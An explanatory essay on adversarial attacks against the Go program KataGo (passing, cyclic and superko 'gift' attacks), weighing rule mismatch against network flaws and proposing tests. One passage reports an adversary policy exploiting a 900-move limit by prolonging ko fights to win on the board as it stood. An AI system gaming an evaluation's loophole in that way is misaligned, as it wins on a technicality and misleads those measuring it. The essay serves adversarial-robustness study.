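Many critics based their case on the final board positions. In a reposted thread from Reddit's machine-learning forum, where xutw21 had shared the paper, Dendriform1491 wrote that the black stones inside KataGo's territory had no space to make eyes, that KataGo had passed correctly as White, and that only the counting was wrong. Bitter_Ad_7063, who claimed a rank of 6 dan, said any decent player would see from the boards that KataGo had won. On the OGS server's forum, in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), shinuito reported that automatic scoring handled an example game without trouble under Chinese rules.

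The researchers largely agree. On their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they write that KataGo is "in a way" right to be confident, because it could easily capture most of the adversary's stones and win decisively. In an appendix to the final paper, Wang and colleagues add that a human might well pass in a similar position, believing the game was already won.

KataGo would also have been in a good position if the adversary had claimed that its scattered stones were alive. The adversary always passes last in these games, so under the AGA's rules KataGo would move first when play resumed and could start capturing them.

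KellinPelrine, another commenter in the Reddit thread, noticed that in some of the example games, two moves in a row were enough to capture something and change whether a group was alive. One pass gives the adversary only one extra move, so KataGo's groups may still have been safe, but the boards were less settled than some critics suggested. The example games also don't show how many of the adversary's 1,047 wins would have gone to KataGo under human rules. Somebody would have to judge each final position to find out.

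Still, for most people who play Go, KataGo's typical pass was not a blunder. The pass could reflect either a rule mismatch or a model flaw that users may not mind, depending on the rules KataGo trained under.

### Did KataGo train under different rules?

Many critics assumed that KataGo, a program popular with human players, had learned from games scored the human way. ThatSpysASpy said so in xutw21's thread, and KellinPelrine made the suspicion more precise. KataGo's documentation lists settings that correspond to Tromp-Taylor rules, but these give the same result as human scoring only if the players capture the dead stones first. The existence of those settings doesn't show that KataGo had learned to make the captures, because all its training games could have used a more human version of the rules that didn't require them.

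Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the paper, replied under the name ARGleave. He quoted Wu's 2019 paper, according to which the training games used Tromp-Taylor rules but didn't require players to capture stones within pass-alive territory. KellinPelrine thought this proved the objection, because if KataGo didn't have to capture dead stones in its territory during training but did in the test, that difference was "100% of the exploit".

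This would have been decisive if KataGo's territory in the test games had been pass-alive. Gleave explained that it wasn't, because the adversary ends the game well before KataGo has made its territory that secure. In the example they were discussing, Black could have surrounded and captured White's stones if White had kept passing. KataGo would therefore have had to capture the dead stones in training too.

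Gleave also said that the researchers had not changed the scoring code in their copy of KataGo. A separate script scored one set of matches, played against simple hand-written programs, and he said they had checked that its results agreed with KataGo's.

KellinPelrine then pointed out that Black's corner wasn't pass-alive either, and that if neither side had any territory, White should win on komi. Gleave replied that territory doesn't have to be pass-alive to count. The pass-alive test only decides which stones are removed before scoring, and Black's corner counted because it had no white stones in it.

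A single doomed stone can change the winner of the earlier made-up game, in which each side has 50 stones and a walled-off corner holds 60 empty points. If the adversary plays Black and the corner has no white stones in it, the adversary wins 110 to 56½. But if one of White's 50 stones is in the corner, with no hope of surviving, the remaining 59 empty points reach both colours and count for neither, so White wins 56½ to 50.

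The commenter KellinPelrine accepted the explanation and wrote that there was now "a lot of evidence" that the attack was more than an exploit against the rules. KataGo seemed unable to evaluate pass-alive territory properly, even though its training had included such territory.

The 2023 paper lists a Kellin Pelrine among its authors, but the 2022 workshop abstract by Wang and colleagues doesn't. If this is the same Pelrine who criticized the attack, one of its clearest critics later joined the team behind it.

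Gleave's answer also holds for KataGo's other area-scoring settings. According to KataGo's documentation, an area-scored game is counted as soon as normal play ends, with no extra phase for capturing dead stones. None of these settings would have given KataGo the territory it lost in the example games. Under territory scoring, KataGo could still have captured the stones in the extra phases after two passes.

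### Did a setting make KataGo pass politely?

ThatSpysASpy suggested that KataGo's developers might have rewarded it for passing once it was far enough ahead, since people would otherwise find it annoying to play against. KataGo does have features like this. Its friendlyPassOk option encourages it to pass when the game looks nearly over by simple rules of thumb, and Gleave also mentioned bonuses that favour passing when the score is close. KataGo also predicts which stones are dead so that it can propose removing them when it plays on a Go server.

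Wang and colleagues disabled the options that make KataGo play in a more human way. They ran most of their games with KataGo's match command, which is meant for games between programs and doesn't support those options. For a minority of games, including those against people and other AI systems, they used the Go Text Protocol with the same Tromp-Taylor rules and turned those options off.

Unless the researchers misreported their settings, this rules out a politeness option as the cause. Such an option also wouldn't explain why KataGo's value output put its chance of winning near 100% just before a heavy defeat. A program that passed only because of this option could still predict that it was about to lose.

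Wang and colleagues reject the idea that KataGo had learned to play in a more human way. Their settings can't rule it out, because turning off an option doesn't change what the network learned. KataGo also trained under territory scoring, where a player can lose points by capturing dead stones before passing. In those games it was often right to pass with dead stones still on the board, and the network might have carried that habit over to area scoring.

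### How much of the training used the test's rules?

In the same appendix, Wang and colleagues say that modified Tromp-Taylor rules made up a plurality of KataGo's training data, meaning that no other combination of rules was more common. A footnote gives Wu's estimate of the share, from private correspondence, as "a few %". He said the figure would grow to about 10 per cent, or even 20, if it included games with small differences in the rules, such as those on self-capture and repeated positions, which he thought shouldn't matter for the attack.

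The two statements are compatible. KataGo's training varied the scoring method, the rules on repeated positions and suicide, and two less familiar options: taxation, which leaves some of the empty points a player surrounds unscored, and the button, which gives a small bonus to the first player to pass. If there had been 30 equally common combinations, each would have made up about 3 per cent of the data and been a plurality in the paper's sense.

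Gleave's claim on Reddit that KataGo "was primarily trained with" Tromp-Taylor rules is harder to defend. He cited Wu's 2019 paper, which describes an earlier version of KataGo whose network did not yet take the scoring method as an input. For the later network that the researchers attacked, even Wu's highest figure for Tromp-Taylor training is far below half.

Even a few per cent of KataGo's training is a large number of games. Wang and colleagues count 56.6 million self-play games in the training of Latest. If 3 per cent of them used exactly the test's rules, that would be about 1.7 million games. At 10 to 20 per cent, it would be 5.7 to 11.3 million. The passing adversary, by comparison, trained on fewer than 92,000 games.

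Wu's estimates may also leave out some relevant games. The relevant rule, that dead stones outside pass-alive territory stay on the board for scoring, applies under all of KataGo's area-scoring options. KataGo could therefore have learned much the same lesson about clearing those stones away from games with a different taxation rule.

KataGo could have learned from other training games that passing was harmless. Under territory scoring, the players can still capture dead stones after two passes. With the button, the first pass of the game doesn't count towards the two that end it, so the player who makes it gets another turn. The network's rules input should let it tell these games apart, though it may not have learned to.

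None of the percentages measures how often training games reached positions like the adversary's, so KataGo could have trained extensively under the test's rules and still have seen almost no positions like the ones that made it lose. If one game in 100,000 reached such a position, 1.7 million games under those rules would have included only 17 examples, in a training run that used about 2.9 billion recorded positions.

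### Does the effect of search settle the matter?

People who think the network is at fault often point out that KataGo stops making the losing pass when it searches. If its search had scored finished games the way humans do, it would have found that two passes in a row led to a win, and more search would have made KataGo more likely to pass. Instead, the search found a loss and KataGo kept playing. So the program had the right rules available, and the network misjudged the position.

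This is good evidence that the search and the referee used the same rules, but it doesn't show which rules the network learned from. A program could show the same pattern as KataGo even if its losing pass came from a rule mismatch. Suppose it trained entirely on games in which people removed dead stones by agreement, and its operator then added a search that scores finished games by Tromp-Taylor rules. Without search, the program would pass with dead stones on the board, as it learned to do. With search, it would try two passes, find that it would lose, and capture the stones.

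For KataGo, the missing evidence comes from its training. The network learned to copy the moves that its search preferred, so it matters whether that search was good enough to reject a losing pass. Wu told Wang and colleagues that KataGo's full searches used 600 visits in the first day or two of training, then 1,000, and later 1,500. Posting as icosaplex in xutw21's thread, he explained that the 1,500 figure applied to the positions recorded for training. KataGo used fewer visits for the moves in between.

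In the final tests, 32 visits were enough to defeat the attack. A search with at least 600 visits would almost certainly have rejected the losing pass if a similar position had come up in an area-scored training game. The network would then have learned to prefer another move. Gleave made the related argument on Reddit that, because KataGo's training teaches the network to imitate its search, the network shouldn't be especially weak when it plays alone.

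The hypothetical program would have learned to pass because passing was right in its training games. KataGo, by contrast, would have learned from its area-scored games not to pass in these positions, provided it encountered them.

### Why might the network have missed the lesson?

Another commenter in xutw21's thread, ummicantthinkof1, suggested why those positions might have been rare. During training, KataGo may have searched a move that placed a hopeless stone in the opponent's territory, found that the opponent had a good reply, and chosen another move. The game would then never have reached the position in which the opponent had to decide whether to pass. Because the network trains on positions from games, not on every position the search examines, it wouldn't have learned the reply.

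Background-Try3987 instead thought the positions were missing because a losing player keeps going until there is nowhere left to play, so most of the dead stones are gone by the time anyone passes. The commenter also claimed, without giving a source, that 90 per cent of training games ended on an estimate of who was winning instead of a count.

If losing players did keep adding stones, some training games should have had the kind of clutter the adversary creates, but they might not have had an opponent that passed at the right moment. Wu seems to have had something similar in mind when he suggested training the network on more of these positions, so that it would learn not to pass and to predict that its opponent would pass in reply. If the network predicts that the opponent will play on, it will rate passing as low-risk because it would get another turn.

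Wu thought the adversary's positions were very different from KataGo's training games. He described a similar problem in ordinary Go with the flying dagger, an opening pattern with many branches and unusual moves. Several programs that learned from self-play, including Leela Zero and ELF, explored too few of its variations and badly misjudged them. Experienced human players could learn those variations and exploit the programs. According to Wu, KataGo avoids the problem only because its developers added human-chosen variations to its training.

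The scoring rules don't explain KataGo's weakness in the flying dagger. That weakness shows that self-play can leave large gaps even in positions that humans study and play, so a similar gap in the adversary's much stranger positions is plausible. It doesn't show what caused the early passes. The network may have seen too few examples, or it may have carried over behavior it learned under territory scoring. In either case, it made a losing choice under rules it had trained on, which is a model flaw.

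KataGo's loss can count as a model flaw even if its developers never specifically trained it to resist this trick. A student who has learned the rules of arithmetic can still get an unfamiliar calculation wrong. The answer is wrong however many similar problems the student has practised, though the amount of practice may affect how surprising the mistake is.

The thread's other proposed mismatch was in the amount of search rather than the scoring rules. According to ummicantthinkof1, the researchers tested the network with far fewer visits than the 600 or more per search used in its training. The low visit count helps explain why the network's mistake went uncorrected, but it would have caused no trouble if the network had judged the pass correctly.

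### Was KataGo doing what its users wanted?

A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* argued that the researchers had beaten the server or the ruleset, not KataGo. Developers could make KataGo capture every dead stone before passing, but the participant thought this would make it less fun to play against and less useful for analysing games. Another participant noted that OGS doesn't offer Tromp-Taylor rules and that all its rulesets let players remove dead stones before counting.

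In another online discussion, one participant thought KataGo deserved praise for passing. In their view, Tromp-Taylor scoring is a convenient substitute for what people mean by winning at Go, and KataGo did what people wanted even though it lost under that scoring.

Except to make automatic scoring easier, few people have any reason to want a player to spend dozens of moves capturing stones that both sides know are dead. To find out whether the attack would spoil an ordinary game against KataGo, human scoring gives the more relevant answer.

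The idea that KataGo passed because it was following human custom doesn't fit the experiments. If it had been, a little more search should not have changed its behaviour. Yet when it searched enough to see the consequences of passing, it behaved less like a human and kept playing, sometimes until the board was almost full. Its passes matched human custom because the network had misjudged the rules in force. People who want KataGo to pass early can turn on the option designed for that.

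KataGo's area-scoring rules differ from what many of its users intend. The difference only requires a program that follows the rules correctly to make some extra captures, which is tedious for its opponent but doesn't make the program lose.

A premature pass can cause trouble for human players, even on a server where they normally remove dead stones. In the OGS thread, a former moderator described a cheat who, a couple of years earlier, had found a way to make a bot pass too early and had used it on multiple accounts. After a second person started using the same trick, the moderator shut down the affected bots, which came back a few days later with a fix. The moderator withheld the technical details, so the trick may have had little in common with the attack on KataGo.

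Tromp-Taylor scoring matters more to people who test Go programs against one another. A participant in the same thread said that CGOS, a server for games between programs, uses a version of it. On Reddit, Gleave called Tromp-Taylor the standard for evaluation in computer Go and noted that Wu had used it to compare KataGo with other programs. The user picardythird called this misleading, saying that researchers used it only occasionally, for convenience, and that human players overwhelmingly used other rules. picardythird was right about human players, but that doesn't make Tromp-Taylor an unfair choice for a program that had trained with it and received it as input.

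### Which explanations remain?

For the games without search, the evidence against a rule mismatch is strong. The researchers gave KataGo the same rules as the referee, and those rules produce a definite score. KataGo's area-scored training games would also have left the dead stones on the board. Much of this depends on the researchers' account of their settings, but Wu, who knew KataGo's training better than anyone, didn't object to the rules. In xutw21's thread he called the research good and interesting overall, but criticised the description of KataGo with 64 visits as "near-superhuman" in positions so far from its training.

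A software error is also a poor explanation for the early passes at one visit, because Wu reportedly found the same weakness in the network itself.

The remaining explanation is a flaw in KataGo's network, though its exact cause is unknown. The critics were right that KataGo would usually have won under the rules people play by, and that the flaw matters little to someone who runs KataGo with a normal amount of search, but they wrongly concluded that KataGo had played correctly under its own rules.

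## What do real rule ambiguities and rule mismatches look like?

Most real gaps in the rules of Go concern repeated positions or a few odd shapes in the corner. They decide very few games, but referees, server programmers and the developers of Go AIs have all had to settle them.

### Shapes that need a ruling

Traditional Japanese rules specify the outcome for certain shapes. The best-known example is the "bent four in the corner", where Black can attack a white corner group by starting a ko. In a ko, the two sides could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the rules forbid immediate recapture. To take the stone back, a player must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Black can wait until the end of the game, remove White's threats, and then start the ko and win it.

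Black can't remove every kind of threat, so White might survive if the players played the position out. Under traditional Japanese rules, the British Go Association explains, White's group is dead whatever is on the rest of the board. The other rulesets in its comparison require the players to play the position out, so the group can be dead under Japanese rules and alive under Chinese ones. This is a difference between rulesets rather than an ambiguity, because each ruleset gives one answer.

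A rarer corner shape, called three-points-without-capturing, creates a real ambiguity. The traditional ruling gave one player three points there without requiring her to capture anything. According to KataGo's documentation, the modern Japanese rules treat the position as a seki, and the same player must accept two points or get none. An organiser who announces "Japanese rules" without giving a year hasn't told the players which score applies.

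The modern rules also have trouble defining seki in general. In a 2019 reply to lightvector, Bill Spight, who has written his own Japanese-style ruleset, said seki had proved so hard to formalise that the 1989 rules introduced a new concept, the "anti-seki", without clearly defining it.

Wu replaced the rulings with extra phases of play, which follow two passes under KataGo's Japanese-style option. In these phases, threats elsewhere on the board no longer help in a ko, so a bent four dies without a special ruling. Three-points-without-capturing usually scores three points, which matches the old ruling but not the 1989 rules.

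This makes the rules exact, but a network still has to learn them. Wu wrote in 2019 that he had "absolutely no confidence" that KataGo would encounter positions like three-points-without-capturing often enough to count them correctly. If it miscounted one, that would be a model flaw, even though the position was once a rules problem.

### What happens when the board repeats?

Sometimes there are three kos on the board and neither player can give way without a serious loss. They capture in one ko after another until the whole board returns to an earlier position. This happens in professional games. The web page *triple ko* lists one between Lee Sedol and Lee Hyung-ro in 1997 and another between Shin Jinseo and Lee Changho in September 2024.

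Under Japanese rules, a Go game stuck in a repeating cycle has no result, and the players normally start again. British tournaments using those rules traditionally called it a draw. The AGA rules forbid the repetition, so one player has to break the cycle.

The Chinese rules on repetition are less clear. As written, they appear to forbid any move that recreates an earlier board position, but KataGo's documentation notes that real tournaments often don't apply this. According to the British Go Association, which cites a meeting of the International Go Rules Forum, the rules were meant to forbid repetition only by an ordinary ko or by a manoeuvre called sending-two-returning-one. Under this interpretation, if any other cycle arises and neither player gives way, the referee may declare a draw or order a replay.

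Two people could thus apply "Chinese rules" to the same triple ko and disagree about whether the game was a draw. Programmers must choose one reading and put it in the code, because they can't leave the matter to a referee. The organisers of computer tournaments on KGS chose the strict ban on repetition. KataGo's simple-ko option instead ends the game with no result when a position comes up for the third time without a pass in between.

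### Why did KataGo's developers revise its Japanese rules?

The position behind the 2021 revision was a double ko death, in which a player's trapped stones depend on two kos. Whenever she captures in one, her opponent captures in the other, so the stones never escape. Japanese players count them as dead without requiring the opponent to use a move on them.

In the forum thread *KataGo rules bug* (December 2020), Wu reported that KataGo's rules could make the opponent lose a point for this. In the first of the two extra phases, a player must use a turn to lift the block on a ko before she can retake in it. She still loses a point for each unnecessary move in her own territory, so she wants to hold the position without playing more stones than the other side.

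Suppose the trapped stones are Black's:

1. Black captures in the first ko.
2. White captures in the second.
3. Black spends a turn lifting the block on the second ko.
4. White tries to lift the block on the first, but the old rule doesn't let her.

The old rule allowed a player to lift a block only where retaking would be an ordinary ko capture of one stone. At step 4, retaking would capture three stones, so White had to make the capture on the board and lost a point by doing so. Under Wu's new wording, she can lift the block on any single blocked stone with one liberty left, whatever else the move would capture.

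Wu called this a rules bug, but he said the program had followed its written rules exactly. The fault was in the rules, which differed from the Japanese rules users thought they were playing by. Robert Jasiek, who has written a commentary on the 1989 rules, accepted the change as a patch but argued that KataGo's rules still weren't Japanese in style. He also claimed that the official rule about passing for a ko doesn't produce the intended result in some positions.

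The repair removed one mismatch but created the one mentioned earlier, between older networks and newer versions of the program. A network trained before the change may still evaluate positions as if White loses a point in a double ko death, so its evaluation can be wrong in a game decided by half a point.

### A review that used the wrong rules

KataGo also seemed faulty when people used it to review human games on small boards. In *Bug in KataGo 9x9*, a thread on the OGS forum, Wu explained that the program was applying Tromp-Taylor rules, while the players intended to remove dead stones before counting.

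For example, on the earlier Board A with the extra white stone on b3, a Tromp-Taylor analysis would show White's pass as a game-losing mistake, although the players themselves would count the game as a win for White.

Wu described this as a mismatch between computer and human rules. KataGo's analysis was correct for the rules it was using, so more training under those rules wouldn't have helped. The passing attack took place under the same scoring rule, but there KataGo's network failed to predict that passing would lose.

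As a stopgap, Wu suggested skipping the analysis of any move that directly follows an opponent's pass, because only then could another pass end the game. He also promised an option that would make KataGo assume during analysis that passes can't end the game. Under that assumption, White can always capture the dead stone later, so her pass would no longer look like a blunder.

### How do two programs agree on dead stones?

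When two programs play each other on KGS, neither can appeal to good sense and mutual trust. *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS*, an unofficial page with the rules of a series of tournaments, describes a protocol that gives them a chance to agree and otherwise makes them play on:

1. After two consecutive passes, the server asks each program for a list of dead stones.
2. If the lists differ, the game resumes, and the server sends a special clean-up command to ask for further moves.
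3. After two more consecutive passes, both programs report that no stones are dead, and the server scores the board as it stands.

A program gains nothing by marking its dead stones as alive, as long as its opponent can capture them. The tournaments use area scoring, so the opponent loses no points by doing so. If the passing adversary had played under this protocol, its scattered stones would have had to survive a second round of play.

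Under the protocol, a program that lacks either the command for listing dead stones or the one for clean-up reports that no stones are dead. The page warns entrants that a program without proper support may lose games it has won, because the server may count the opponent's dead stones as alive. It encourages entrants to have their programs keep playing until the status of every group is clear.

### Sending two stones and getting one back

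Superko matters in so few games that Wu, posting as lightvector (2018), asked in *Superko differences* whether its two main versions ever led to different results. Others replied that they do, but only in quite rare positions. A few years later, an adversary learned to steer KataGo into positions where a superko rule made it lose the game.

The attack relies on sending-two-returning-one. Board C is a made-up example in the corner of a larger board. White's outer stones are safe.

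**Board C**

```
    a b c d
5   W W W .
4   B B W .
3   . B W .
2   B B W W
1   . W . W
```

Black's group has one eye, at a3, and can't make another. If Black plays a1, White captures the whole group at a3. White doesn't need to do anything yet, and can capture the group later by playing c1, a1 and a3. Suppose she plays a1 first instead:

1. White plays a1. Her stones on a1 and b1 now have one liberty between them, at c1.
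2. Black plays c1 and captures both. The new black stone has one liberty, at b1.
3. White plays b1 and captures that stone.

White has sacrificed two stones and captured one, and the board is back to where it was before she started. Her first move threatened Black's group, but Black's capture dealt with the threat, so White has only used up her turn.

Positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, so the third move is illegal. White has to play somewhere else, and Black then plays b1. This makes a second eye at a1, so the dead group now lives. Under area scoring, nine points go from White to Black, which shifts the margin by 18.

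White may still be able to recover by making a threat elsewhere. If Black answers it, capturing at b1 no longer repeats an earlier board position, so the capture is legal. The attack therefore works best when the victim has few such threats.

Situational superko forbids repeating a position only if the same player is to move. It was White's turn before her gift and would be Black's after her recapture, so the recapture is legal. The table assumes that Black placed a stone just before the gift and that the position hadn't occurred earlier. The last two rows use the British Go Association's definitions.

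| Rule | What a move may not do | White's recapture at b1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ko | Restore the position from just before the opponent's last move | Legal |
| Positional superko | Recreate any earlier board position | Illegal |
| Situational superko | Recreate an earlier position with the same player to move | Legal |
| Natural situational superko | Recreate a position that the same player created before | Legal |
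| Chinese superko | Repeat a position by an ordinary ko or sending-two-returning-one | Illegal |

### The gift attack

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. KataGo's developers had spent a year training it to resist cyclic attacks, in which an adversary captures a large ring-shaped group. Wang and colleagues had discovered this kind of attack by training a new adversary against the version of KataGo that couldn't pass early. Tseng and colleagues started from an early adversary that had not learned the cyclic attack and found a new weakness. KataGo kept offering two stones for no good reason, and the adversary captured them when the superko rule would stop KataGo from capturing one in return.

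The adversary won 91 per cent of its games when KataGo used 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits. Training the adversary, including the version it started from, took about 6 per cent of the computation used to train its victim.

The project page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo, playing White, estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. KataGo offered the first gift at move 206, when accepting it couldn't yet save a dead group. It offered another at move 344. The adversary captured two stones, superko prevented KataGo from recapturing, and the adversary made a second eye at move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but the same thing happened on the other side of the board from move 366, and it lost by 10½ points.

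The attack's win rate falls steeply once KataGo searches with more than 1,024 visits. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, copied the attack by hand and beat KataGo at one visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits because KataGo never played the gift. The researchers suspect that KataGo must rate the gift highly enough to play it without searching far enough to find what follows, which is hard for a human to arrange.

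The adversary used 600 visits per move, slightly more than KataGo's 512, but the difference doesn't explain its success. Tseng and colleagues tested it and two other adversaries with less search, and all three won between 13 and 29 per cent of their games even with no search.

Training exposed one loophole in the experiment's own rules. The researchers stopped games after 900 moves and scored whatever was on the board. The adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights, which could have let it win from positions it would have lost if play had continued. When the researchers began counting games that reached the limit as losses for the adversary, the share of such games fell from 59 to 22 per cent. A heavier penalty reduced it to zero. The ten sample games on the project page ended after 289 to 415 moves, so the gift attack doesn't depend on this loophole.

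### Is the gift a blunder or a technicality?

Since the attack works because of an obscure rule, one might suspect that KataGo lost on a technicality. Tseng and colleagues give three reasons for blaming KataGo:

- It had trained with superko rules.
- Its network receives an input that marks moves made illegal by superko.
- The gift wouldn't have benefited it even without superko.

The first reason is the most important. The ban on the recapture is clear, and KataGo had trained on games with such bans. It also had a better option, which was to keep the two stones, as a human player in its position would.

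The second reason is weaker than it sounds because the input marks only moves that are illegal in the current position. On Board C, the recapture becomes illegal only after White has made the gift and Black has accepted it. Until then, the network has to predict the ban or rely on search to reach the position where the input marks the recapture as illegal.

The third reason shows that KataGo had nothing to gain, but not that the gift would lose under other rules. Under simple ko or situational superko, White can recapture, and the gift on Board C amounts to a pass, which may lose nothing late in the game. So people who play by AGA rules might not mind this flaw much. It would matter more in China, where many tournaments that don't apply full superko still ban sending-two-returning-one.

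In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research on the forum LessWrong, KataGo's developer suggested why the network had missed the danger. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, but they are usually harmless because the players place the stones in a different order. Suppose White's first stone on Board C had been on a1 instead of b1, and she had then added b1. Black could still capture both stones by playing c1, but White's recapture at b1 would create a new position, so superko wouldn't forbid it. The network may have learned that the shape is safe without learning that its safety depends on the order of the moves.

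The developer also found that the network's raw predictions for positions from the attack didn't vary when he changed the superko rule. The network plays as if the recapture were always legal. KataGo's loss reflects a model flaw because it had trained with superko and still hadn't learned when the rule mattered. A program trained only under simple ko would play the same way, but its loss would reflect a rule mismatch.

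In February 2024, the developer added positions from the attack to KataGo's training. The same adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits against the network from May of that year, but a new cyclic attack still beat it.

### What would happen under simple ko?

Researchers could measure how much the attack depends on superko by replaying the lost games under simple ko. Each game could restart just after the adversary accepts the decisive gift, with KataGo free to recapture. If KataGo won most of them, the adversary's wins would depend on superko's ban on recapturing, and this adversary would pose little threat to people who play under simple ko. KataGo's gift would still be a mistake under positional superko. If KataGo kept losing, it must have made another mistake unrelated to superko.

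New matches under simple ko would test something slightly different. The researchers would have to change the rule in both KataGo's input and the referee's code, or the two would follow different rules. Because the adversary had trained under the old rule, a low win rate wouldn't rule out a successful attack by an adversary trained under simple ko.

Tseng and colleagues don't report either experiment, and nobody else appears to have published one. The closest evidence is the developer's check of the network's outputs, which shows that the network ignores the superko rule in these positions but doesn't show how many of the games KataGo would have won without the rule.

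## Which tests tell the explanations apart?

Several tests could show why an adversary wins, including replaying the gift games under simple ko. Some need only the finished game records, while others require training a new attacker or even a new Go program. This section lists them roughly from least to most work. Most can give the same result under more than one explanation, so choosing between explanations usually takes several tests.

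### What can the game records show?

The researchers should first check that the software applies the rules in its documentation. KataGo's rules are exact enough to write a second scoring program from them and compare its results with the original software's on every final board. If the two programs give different winners, the loss may be a software error. Boards A and B are good test cases, especially because Board B's score should change when suicide is legal.

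The check should also include awkward positions. Suppose Black's pass-alive stones enclose a three-by-three area that is empty except for a dead white stone in one corner. Only the centre point has no black neighbour, so the area counts as Black's pass-alive territory. The white stone is removed, and Black scores 9 points there. If Black adds a stone in the centre, however, White could capture that stone by playing enough moves in a row. The area now borders a black stone that isn't pass-alive, so it no longer qualifies. The dead white stone stays on the board, and each player scores 1 point there. KataGo's documentation lists this as a known flaw, accepted to keep the definition simpler. A second scoring program that corrected the flaw would disagree with KataGo even if neither program had a bug.

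Other settings can be wrong even when the scorer is correct. Wang and colleagues report that a typo swapped the komi for 8-by-8 and 9-by-9 boards while their adversaries were training, though the typo didn't affect the komi in their full-sized matches.

A win can also depend on a setting that has nothing to do with scoring. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary that begins each game with several passes. When the adversary plays Black, KataGo could win immediately on komi by passing too, but a setting called conservativePass prevents this. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. The researchers think training with it off would have produced a different attack, but the win rate they measured applies only to KataGo with the setting on.

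The next test is to rescore the finished games under other rules. If the adversary still wins, the scoring rule doesn't explain its success. If the winner changes, the win depends on the rule, but the victim may still have made a mistake under the rules it trained on.

Re-scoring can mislead because the players chose their moves under the original rule. Suppose KataGo plays 30 moves to capture dead stones in its own territory while its opponent passes, and wins by 20 points under area scoring. Under territory scoring, those moves reduce its score by 30 points, so it loses by 10. If KataGo had been playing under territory scoring, it could have left the stones alone and kept its lead.

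Rescoring a game also requires deciding which stones are dead. If KataGo's own network decides, any mistake it makes about a group will carry over into the new score.

Re-scoring tests only the scoring rules. In the gift attack, superko has already helped the adversary's dead group live by the time the game ends. The group is alive on the final board under any scoring method, so the win would appear not to depend on the rules. Only replaying the game from the gift without superko could reveal the rule's effect.

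Games that end in resignation need no re-scoring, because no scoring rule decided them. Kellin Pelrine also copied the cyclic attack by hand, and he won by resignation against KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero.

If the status of the stones is in doubt, a strong player other than the adversary or the victim can take over both sides and play on from the final position. If the victim's side wins, the adversary's win depended on the game stopping when it did. If the adversary's side wins, the victim had already lost on the board. KataGo's territory-scoring option is convenient for this test because its extra phases let play continue after two passes without penalising captures.

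However, the replacement player may share the victim's weakness. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black can always win by connecting groups whenever White threatens to separate them. They consider this easy for a human, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 per cent of the games. The same risk applies to the cyclic attack, which has beaten several leading programs. In such positions, a human expert may be a better judge than a program that is usually much stronger at Go.

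### Had the victim learned the rules?

Re-scoring and resumed play can show that a win depends on the rules, but not whether the victim had learned those rules. If the victim's network takes the rules as input, researchers can change only that input and keep the board and move history fixed. For the passing attack, they could compare area scoring with territory scoring. A network that had learned the difference should be much less likely to pass under area scoring, where the dead stones would make it lose. If it is equally likely to pass under both, it fails to apply a rule it trained on, which is a model flaw. If it passes only under territory scoring, and the operator selected territory scoring by mistake, the loss comes from a rule mismatch.

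Nobody appears to have published this comparison for the passing attack. The developer did this kind of test for the gift attack by checking the superko setting, and the result suggests a model flaw.

The test needs positions where the best move definitely depends on the rule, because in other positions an unchanged prediction may be correct. It also needs a realistic move history. Wang and colleagues criticise a different attack on KataGo, which added two moves to a board, because the altered history implied that KataGo had just chosen a bad move. Finally, each rule setting must mean the same thing in the test as it did in training, so KataGo's older networks can't be tested on the revised Japanese-style rules.

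Giving the victim more search can reveal wrong rule settings. If its search scores finished games by different rules from the referee's, more search may make the victim more confident in a losing move. If more search makes the victim abandon the move, its search probably scores games as the referee does, though its network may still have learned other rules.

If the victim keeps making the same mistake however much it searches, the consequences may lie too far ahead for the search to find. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo, using a million visits per move, had lost to the cyclic attack. Each was the last position in its game from which KataGo could still win. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

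An adversary's win rate can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the victim's judgement. Wang and colleagues point out that an adversary that models KataGo without search will predict KataGo's moves less accurately as KataGo searches more. The adversary may also never have trained against a victim that searched so much. Or the extra search may lead KataGo away from the kind of position the attack needs, without helping it judge such positions.

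To get around these problems, they selected ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an early version of the cyclic adversary with 1,600 visits. Again, each was KataGo's last chance to win. They then ran longer searches on the same boards:

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo's top choice was a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

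Ten hand-picked positions are a small sample, but the adversary's ability to predict KataGo can't affect these results. They suggest that search improves KataGo's judgement. In full matches, the cyclic adversary still won 72 per cent of its games when KataGo used ten million visits. Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 parallel search threads to finish those games in a reasonable time, though, and KataGo tends to play worse with more threads if the number of visits stays the same.

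The victim's predicted result is easy to compare with the actual one, because the network makes a prediction at every move. If the network predicts that passing will lose but the program passes anyway, a setting or a software error may be responsible. If the network confidently predicts a win and the program loses, the network has misjudged the position under the evaluation rules. The cause could be a model flaw or a rule mismatch, since a program trained on human-scored games would also predict a win with dead stones on the board.

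KataGo's predicted margins in the passing games might also help. If they were close to the margins with the dead stones removed, the network might have been scoring the games as if those stones were already gone. But it might also have been predicting that the adversary would play on, leaving time to capture them. Nobody appears to have published this comparison either.

A more informative test is whether the victim predicts its loss before the game ends. In the cyclic games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the adversary captures its group, and then predicts a loss. That prediction matches the referee's result, which would be surprising if KataGo and the referee were following different rules. KataGo made no such prediction in the passing games.

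Any program sometimes misjudges who is winning, so these predictions need a baseline. Wang and colleagues compared the cyclic games with KataGo's games against itself. In the games KataGo lost to the adversary, its prediction error was unusually high until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

The training data could help explain a model flaw. KataGo's training games are public, so researchers could check how often someone passed with many capturable stones still on the board, and under which scoring rule. If such passes were common under area scoring, a lack of examples would be a poor explanation for KataGo's early passes. If they were rare, or happened mostly under territory scoring, the network might have had little chance to learn when passing loses.

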